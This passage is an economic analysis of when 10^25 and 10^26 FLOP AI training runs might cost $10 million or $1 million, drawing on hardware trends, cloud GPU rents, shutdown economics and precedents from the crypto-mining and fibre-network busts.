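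Suppose that servers account for 60% of the owner's $5 million and their cost halves every 1.7 years, while the remaining 40% halves only every 2.4 years. The 10^25 FLOP run then reaches $1 million in mid-2031, about seven months later than in the table. The 10^26 FLOP run reaches it in early 2038, almost two years later than in the table, because the slower-falling part makes up a growing share of the cost over time.

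Electricity alone currently puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run above $1 million. On GB200s, at 12 cents per GPU-hour, it comes to about $3.3 million. At the current rate of improvement, the electricity bill for this run will fall below $1 million around 2031.

Even the most distant target in the table requires at most a 220-fold fall in cost, which is well within physical limits. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates that computing per dollar could reach at most about 100,000 times that of the H100. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes 4-bit arithmetic and electricity at about one cent per kilowatt-hour. But with *GATE*'s limit for 16-bit arithmetic and the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes for American data centres, the electricity for 10^26 FLOP would cost about $8,000.

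### Margins and rival chips

Costs could fall faster if competition reduced NVIDIA's large margin. If NVIDIA had to cut its prices from four times the cost of making its systems to twice that cost, server prices would halve and an owner's cost per operation would fall by 30%, about as much as it falls in ten months on the central trend.

Google and Amazon already have chips that rival Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an Nvidia H100 and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times, compared with 1.8 for Nvidia's GB200 and 2.3 for its GB300. These figures overstate the advantage of the Google and Amazon chips, because Epoch AI counted what the two companies pay their manufacturers, not what a customer would pay. The two chips have had little effect on the average so far, since together they made up only 5% of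 spending in that quarter.

Google itself does get the lower cost, $3.2 million for 10^25 FLOP on its Ironwood chips. On the central trend, that would fall to $1 million in late 2029, a year earlier than for an owner of GB200s. Google and Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs directly to other companies. If enough buyers switched to TPUs, the average price-performance of new chips could rise quickly without any technical progress, although Google would presumably raise its margin as long as customers had no cheaper alternative.

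### Comparison with earlier projections

Published work has mostly projected the cost of each year's largest run or of reaching a given level of performance, and rarely the cost of a fixed number of operations. One can still derive such a projection from its assumptions. In 2023, Epoch AI expected price-performance to double every two and a half years. At that rate, a run that cost $50 million in mid-2022 would cost about $15 million in December 2026. The actual cost was 50% higher than this projection for renters and two thirds lower for owners.

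Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe an "access effect", by which cheaper computing and better algorithms let more developers over time train a model that only the richest could afford at first. Their curves are conceptual and have no dates, but the paper cites a doubling time of about two years for the price-performance of AI chips and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 took about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP would have cost up to $47 million. At that doubling time, the run would cost $10 million in the second half of 2027 and $1 million in 2034. The central date for renters to reach $1 million is also 2034, partly by coincidence, because that estimate uses a faster trend but starts later, from the high rents of 2026.

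The access effect is much stronger than the fall in the price of a threshold run, because it also includes better algorithms. For example, Pilz, Heim and Brown report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. With a two-year doubling time, hardware accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of 50 came from needing fewer operations or using the hardware better. A small company may therefore be able to train the equivalent of a 2023 model long before it can afford 10^25 FLOP.

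## How far a collapse in rents could cut the cost

If rents fell by three quarters from their level in early December 2026, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost a renter about $5.5 million. Hardware progress alone would not bring the price that low before 2030. Such a fall would only return rents to roughly the cost of owning the newest chips. In a glut, rents could go lower, because owners keep renting out chips at a loss as long as the rent covers the cost of running them. On any chip now in wide use, that running cost alone would exceed $1 million for a 10^26 FLOP run.

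### When an owner switches a chip off

A cloud company that owns GB200s spends about $1.78 per GPU-hour, most of it to recover the purchase price. Suppose the rent drops to $1.00. The company now loses $0.78 an hour on each chip, but switching the chip off would make the loss larger. It would save perhaps $0.24 in electricity, staff and upkeep and give up $1.00 of income. The purchase price is sunk, meaning that the company has spent the money whatever it does next, and the same is true of interest on the loan that paid for the chip. It therefore pays to keep the chip running as long as

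rent > electricity + staff and upkeep + any space the owner can stop paying for

If the owner of the chips goes bankrupt, lenders or a new owner take them over, usually with less debt, and still do better to rent them out as long as the rent exceeds the running cost. The purchase price matters only in deciding whether to buy more chips. In a glut, new orders therefore stop long before existing chips are switched off, and rents can stay below the full cost of ownership for years.

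### The rents that a $10 million or $1 million run requires

The required rent is the target cost divided by the GPU-hours of the run. The last column compares it with Silicon Data's early December prices of $3.08 for the H100 and $7.21 for the B200.

| Target | H100 | B200 | GB200 | Fall needed from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP for $10 million | $1.42 | $3.24 | $3.60 | about 55% |
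| 10^25 FLOP for $1 million | $0.14 | $0.32 | $0.36 | about 95% |
| 10^26 FLOP for $10 million | $0.14 | $0.32 | $0.36 | about 95% |
| 10^26 FLOP for $1 million | $0.014 | $0.032 | $0.036 | 99.5% |

An ordinary fall in rents would be enough to meet the first target, since one-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025, only 20% above the required rent. Whether rents could fall far enough to meet the other targets depends on how cheaply an owner can run a chip.

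### The electricity floor

Electricity is the one cost that every owner saves by switching a chip off:

electricity per GPU-hour = server power per GPU × cooling overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

An eight-H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per GPU. With the 14% overhead and the price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's data-centre model, electricity costs $0.12 an hour per H100. A GB200, including its share of the rack, draws 1.83 kilowatts and costs $0.17 an hour to power. These figures assume full power, since a training run keeps the chips busy. The $0.12 used for the GB200 in owners' costs above assumes an average draw of 71% of full power.

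The bill is often somewhat higher. In a separate breakdown of power use, Epoch AI estimates that network switches and other equipment outside the servers add another 14%, which would bring the H100 to $0.14 and the GB200 to $0.20. Cooling also varies by site. Patel and Nishball put the overhead at 40% or more in most data centres that rent out space, and about 25% in the newest ones built for GPU clouds.

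Cheap power can outweigh all of this. *Unit Economics*, an unsigned online guide, compares an ordinary grid price with three cents per kilowatt-hour for Crusoe, a cloud company that generates some of its own power. At three cents, the electricity for an H100 costs about $0.04 an hour.

Staff, maintenance and taxes add about $0.07 per GPU-hour for a GB200 in Epoch AI's model. An owner who rents space can also save that rent, at least once the lease runs out. In 2023, Patel and Nishball put the cost of hosting an H100 at $0.32 an hour, covering power and space. The table scales these amounts to other chips in proportion to power, using 14.3 kilowatts for an eight-B200 server.

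| Chip | Electricity only | Running costs in the owner's own building | Running costs in rented space | Rent required for 10^25 FLOP at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $0.12 | $0.17 | $0.32 | $0.14 |
| B200 | $0.17 | $0.23 | $0.45 | $0.32 |
| GB200 | $0.17 | $0.24 | $0.46 | $0.36 |

A price of $1 million for a 10^25 FLOP run on H100s would cover little more than the electricity, so few owners would offer it for long. Owners of B200s and GB200s could offer that price, but only if they have their own building or cannot get out of a lease. At the lowest rent such an owner of GB200s would accept, the run costs about $660,000. A 10^26 FLOP run for $10 million requires the same rents and ten times as many chips.

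A collapse in rents cannot bring the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run down to $1 million. At full power, electricity alone costs $8.5 million on H100s and $4.8 million on GB200s. Even with power at three cents per kilowatt-hour and 8-bit training that is 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, the electricity on GB200s costs $1.1 million to $1.3 million. Even an owner in financial distress would not charge less than the electricity costs, because running the chips would then lose more money than leaving them idle. Reaching $1 million would require chips that do more computation per watt.

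### Falls of 50%, 75% and 90%

Halving rents cuts the cost of a training run as much as doubling price-performance does. The next table shows how many years of hardware progress would match each fall in rents from the December 2026 level. It uses the central doubling time of 1.7 years, with results for the fast (1.4 years) and slow (2.5 years) doubling times in brackets.

| Fall in rents | H100 rent | B200 rent | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Years of hardware progress |
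|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.54 | $3.61 | $11 million | $110 million | 1.7 (1.4–2.5) |
| 75% | $0.77 | $1.80 | $5.5 million | $55 million | 3.4 (2.8–5.0) |
| 90% | $0.31 | $0.72 | $2.2 million | $22 million | 5.6 (4.7–8.3) |

A 50% fall would be ordinary for this market, where H100 contract rents fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025 while AI spending kept growing. After a 75% fall, a B200 would rent for about what it costs to own a GB200, so companies that bought at 2026 prices would roughly break even. Competition should push rents to about this level once supply catches up.

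A 90% fall would mean heavy losses for nearly every owner and would start to remove chips from the market. If rents per operation stay equal across chips, as they were in December 2026, A100s in rented space stop covering their running costs after a fall of about 80%, and H100s after a fall of about 90%. As owners switch chips off, supply shrinks and rents fall more slowly. Rents could fall by more than 90% only if the supply of newer chips alone exceeded demand.

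A collapse in rents would lower the cost of a training run only temporarily. If owners stop buying chips, demand eventually catches up with the chips they have, and rents rise until buying new ones is profitable again. Low rents may last long enough for a 100-day run, but they are a poor basis for forecasting the cost in 2035.

A later crash would start from cheaper hardware. On the central trend, a rented 10^25 FLOP run costs a little under $10 million in December 2028. If rents then fell to a tenth of that trend, the run would cost about $1 million, more than five years before hardware progress alone would bring the cost that low. This would be a severe crash, with rents at less than half the cost of ownership at the time, but rents would still be well above running costs.

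### Graphics cards after the cryptocurrency crash

The closest precedent in hardware is the market for gaming graphics cards in 2022. In 2020 and 2021, people bought NVIDIA's cards in large numbers to mine ether, a cryptocurrency earned by running calculations. The RTX 3080, which launched at $699, resold for roughly $1,800 in the spring of 2021. Ether then fell from about $4,800 in November 2021 to about $1,000 in June 2022, and on 15 September 2022 the Ethereum network switched to a system that needs no mining. By that autumn a used RTX 3080 cost roughly $550, about 70% below its peak.

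Miners behaved as the shutdown rule predicts. They kept their cards running through most of the fall in ether's price because the income still exceeded the electricity bill. After the switch, mining other coins usually earned less than the electricity cost, so most miners turned off or sold their cards. The cards kept some resale value because millions of gamers wanted them.

NVIDIA's revenue from gaming fell from $3.62 billion in the quarter to April 2022 to $1.57 billion two quarters later. The company still priced the RTX 4080 at $1,199 when it released the card that November, while shops were clearing old stock. The crash helped buyers of used cards but not buyers of the next generation.

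Like the mining cards, rented AI clusters get a large part of their demand from one kind of customer. Most of the differences favour higher prices. A software change ended mining income in a single day, and nothing similar could end the use of AI models. But a gamer can use one second-hand card in a home computer, while an H100 in a training cluster sits on a board that only works in a special server, so owners of surplus AI chips would have to find other companies with a use for them.

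### Fibre networks after 2001

Telecommunications companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay optical fibre, on the expectation that internet traffic would double every few months. It roughly doubled every year. William Norton, a specialist in connections between networks, collected typical US prices for carrying internet traffic, per megabit per second and month:

| Year | Price | Change from the year before |
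|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1,200 | |
| 1999 | $800 | −33% |
| 2000 | $675 | −16% |
| 2001 | $400 | −41% |
| 2002 | $200 | −50% |
| 2003 | $120 | −40% |
| 2004 | $90 | −25% |

The price fell 82% between 2000 and 2003, but it had already been dropping about 25% a year and would have reached $285 in 2003 at that pace. The actual price was 58% lower, so the crash reduced it by as much as about three more years of the earlier trend would have. A fall of the same size below the central trend for AI chips would equal about two years of that trend, because it is steeper.

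Bankrupt networks sold for a small part of what they had cost. Global Crossing owed $12.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. An undersea network that had cost Tyco more than $2 billion sold for $130 million. The cables kept carrying traffic, and the new owners could make money at prices that had ruined the previous owners.

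A developer might also save money by buying a bankrupt company's cluster instead of renting one. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs 1,160 GB200s, which cost about $63 million new. At a tenth of that price, the developer would pay $6.3 million for the chips and still own them after the run. Operating them for the 100 days would add about $660,000 if the developer also had a building to house them.

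The financing in 2026 looks similar to that of the fibre boom, with large debts secured on long contracts from a few customers, but the physical assets are quite different. Fibre lasts for decades and needs little power, and operators could multiply its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Most of it had never carried traffic when the crash came. AI chips use a lot of electricity and become outdated within a few years, and nearly all of them were in use for most of 2026. A glut of chips should therefore end sooner than the fibre glut did, and rents should fall less far.

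### What would slow or limit the fall

Lower rents attract customers who could not afford chips before. If total spending on rented chips stayed the same, rents could fall 75% only if the supply of computing quadrupled. A collapse within a year or two would therefore require spending to fall, and there are signs that many customers want to spend more. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that start-ups were renting fewer GPUs than they needed because cloud companies insisted on long contracts or large advance payments.

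Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found such demand even for the A100, which was six years old. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, even though providers listed 13% more of them and the spot price rose 20%. The A100 produced text more cheaply than the H100 on one open model. Ornn argues that long-running agents, batch jobs and reinforcement learning can tolerate slow answers, so they move to whatever chip is cheapest. It does not claim to have shown that open models caused the rise, and there was a general shortage at the time. The figures are weak evidence of how much demand there would be for A100s if B200s were also cheap.

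Long contracts delay the effect on owners, but they do not keep up the market price. According to Nishball and colleagues, large clusters are most commonly rented for five years on a "take-or-pay" basis, meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. A customer with chips it does not need can sublet them at almost any price, as start-ups did in 2024. Because its payments usually include electricity, sublet chips could for a while cost less than the electricity they use.

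Lenders' demand for guarantees also supports the market. They have mostly wanted a contract or guarantee from a large, creditworthy company before lending to a neocloud, and NVIDIA has begun to provide such guarantees. Under a typical six-year guarantee, NVIDIA promises to rent the chips at agreed prices if nobody else will pay more. In an example for the GB300 that Nishball and colleagues put at the lower end, these prices start at $3.68 an hour and average $2.36, which is about what a GB300 costs to own. An owner with that guarantee has no reason to accept $1.00 an hour from anyone else.

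But the guarantee moves the loss to NVIDIA. NVIDIA would then have to pay for large numbers of GPU-hours, and like any other tenant, it would be tempted to sublet the ones it didn't need at low prices. Banks also leave only a modest margin. They want a project's cash income to be at least 1.3 times its loan payments, and at that minimum, a 23% fall in income would leave just enough to cover the payments. Neoclouds without a guarantee could default early in a downturn, and their chips would then pass to owners with lower costs.

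Owners who are short of power may switch old chips off sooner than the shutdown rule suggests. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that each new generation does more work per watt as well as per chip. In 16-bit training, a GB200 does about 1.8 times as much work per kilowatt as an H100. If a site cannot get more electricity, every rack of H100s uses power that could run something more valuable. This would raise the floor on rents for old chips in a boom, but in a glut there would be spare power and little money for replacements.

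A bust would also slow the arrival of better chips. Nishball and colleagues expect AI companies and data-centre builders to owe more than $7 trillion by 2029, and by mid-2026 they regarded financing as one of the main limits on expansion. If lenders withdrew, NVIDIA would sell fewer chips, and memory makers would postpone factories. Rents on existing chips would fall at once by as much as several years of progress would normally lower them, but renters would then wait longer for the next fall in cost.

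### Why the cheapest listings do not price a training run

The lowest listed rents are a weak guide to the cost of a large training run, because such offers are typically for single chips or servers, not for a large cluster. In early September 2026, when H100s rented for around $3 an hour on the main indexes, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed one at $0.158. At that rent, 10^25 FLOP would cost $1.1 million. The listing was probably a minimum bid for interruptible time, or an error, because the slower PCIe version of the H100 cost at least $1.15 on the same page. The cheapest B200 was $3.06 an hour, which would put the run at $9.4 million.

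Small neoclouds would probably be the first to fail in a downturn, but their clusters are often too small for runs of this size. In October 2024, Patel and Nishball found that most new neocloud clusters had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. That many H100s would take 143 days for 10^25 FLOP and almost four years for 10^26. Newer clusters from bankrupt neoclouds would be more useful, since 2,048 B200s could finish the smaller run in about two months. The larger run would still need one of the big sites that AI developers and the largest clouds control, and those would become cheap only if a major tenant left.

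Distressed clusters may also run badly. According to Patel and Nishball, a top operator's cluster of 512 H100s goes about seven days between failures. At that rate, a cluster of 2,900 would fail about every 30 hours. Technicians have to find and fix each fault, and a bankrupt company that has dismissed its engineers will struggle to do that. If utilisation fell from 40% to 30%, the run would cost a third more, which would offset much of the saving from a low rent.

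### The case for a glut and the case for lasting scarcity

Dave Vellante, an analyst at theCUBE Research, expects a glut if usable chips and spending commitments grow faster than income from AI. In SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026), Vellante argues that this could happen even if the technology keeps working. Shortages of memory, chip packaging, networking, power and finished sites hide the problem for now, because companies can't tell that they have ordered too many chips until they can install them. Vellante therefore places the danger at the point when the shortages end, and sees Oracle's data centres for OpenAI as the clearest case of commitments growing faster than income.

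Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, argues in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026) that the weak point is dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic. He writes that the two account for more than $1 trillion of the revenue that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle expect under signed contracts, and at least another $150 billion at neoclouds. OpenAI alone provided about $24 billion of Microsoft's roughly $34 billion of AI revenue in its 2026 financial year. If either developer could not pay, some of the largest clusters in the world would need new tenants at the same time, which is the most direct way a 10^26 FLOP run could become cheap.

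Zitron's total of $4.6 trillion in obligations probably overstates the danger. It adds what the large clouds owe for data centres to what AI developers owe the clouds, so some of the same computing is counted twice. Anthropic could also cancel about half of its $895 billion in commitments. But a cancelled contract frees chips for other customers, as a default does, so the concentration matters for rents even if nobody goes bankrupt.

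SemiAnalysis made the case for scarcity in April 2026, arguing that rising rents encourage cloud companies to buy hardware before it becomes more expensive, which tightens supply further, and keep old chips in use for longer. It said the outlook could change with the arrival of GB300 clusters, the severity of the chip shortage, and the growth of AI developers' revenue. By early December the GB300s had arrived in large numbers, their contract prices had begun to fall, and The Information was reporting unsold servers.

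SemiAnalysis does not expect 2026 rents to last either. In the July example by Nishball and colleagues, a GB300 rented on successive one-year contracts starts at $6.75 an hour and gets cheaper over time, while a six-year contract fixes the price at about $4.00 an hour. At $4.00, a 10^25 FLOP run costs $11 million. Ornn's August estimates imply that a B200's rent in the fourth and fifth years of a contract will be 31% of the one-month price. If the one-month price was close to Ornn's spot price at the time, about $6.10 an hour, a B200 would rent for $1.90 an hour between 2029 and 2031, and the run would cost $5.8 million.

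Like SemiAnalysis, Ornn sells rental data, and it cautions that its long-term prices are analysts' estimates at which nobody has to trade. Still, even those who emphasize scarcity expect rents to fall about as far as competition would push them. They disagree with Vellante and Zitron mainly over whether rents will stop near the cost of ownership or fall below it. A renter could get 10^25 FLOP for $5 million in either case, but getting it for $1 million before the 2030s would require a deeper crash than the price falls after the mining boom or the fibre boom.
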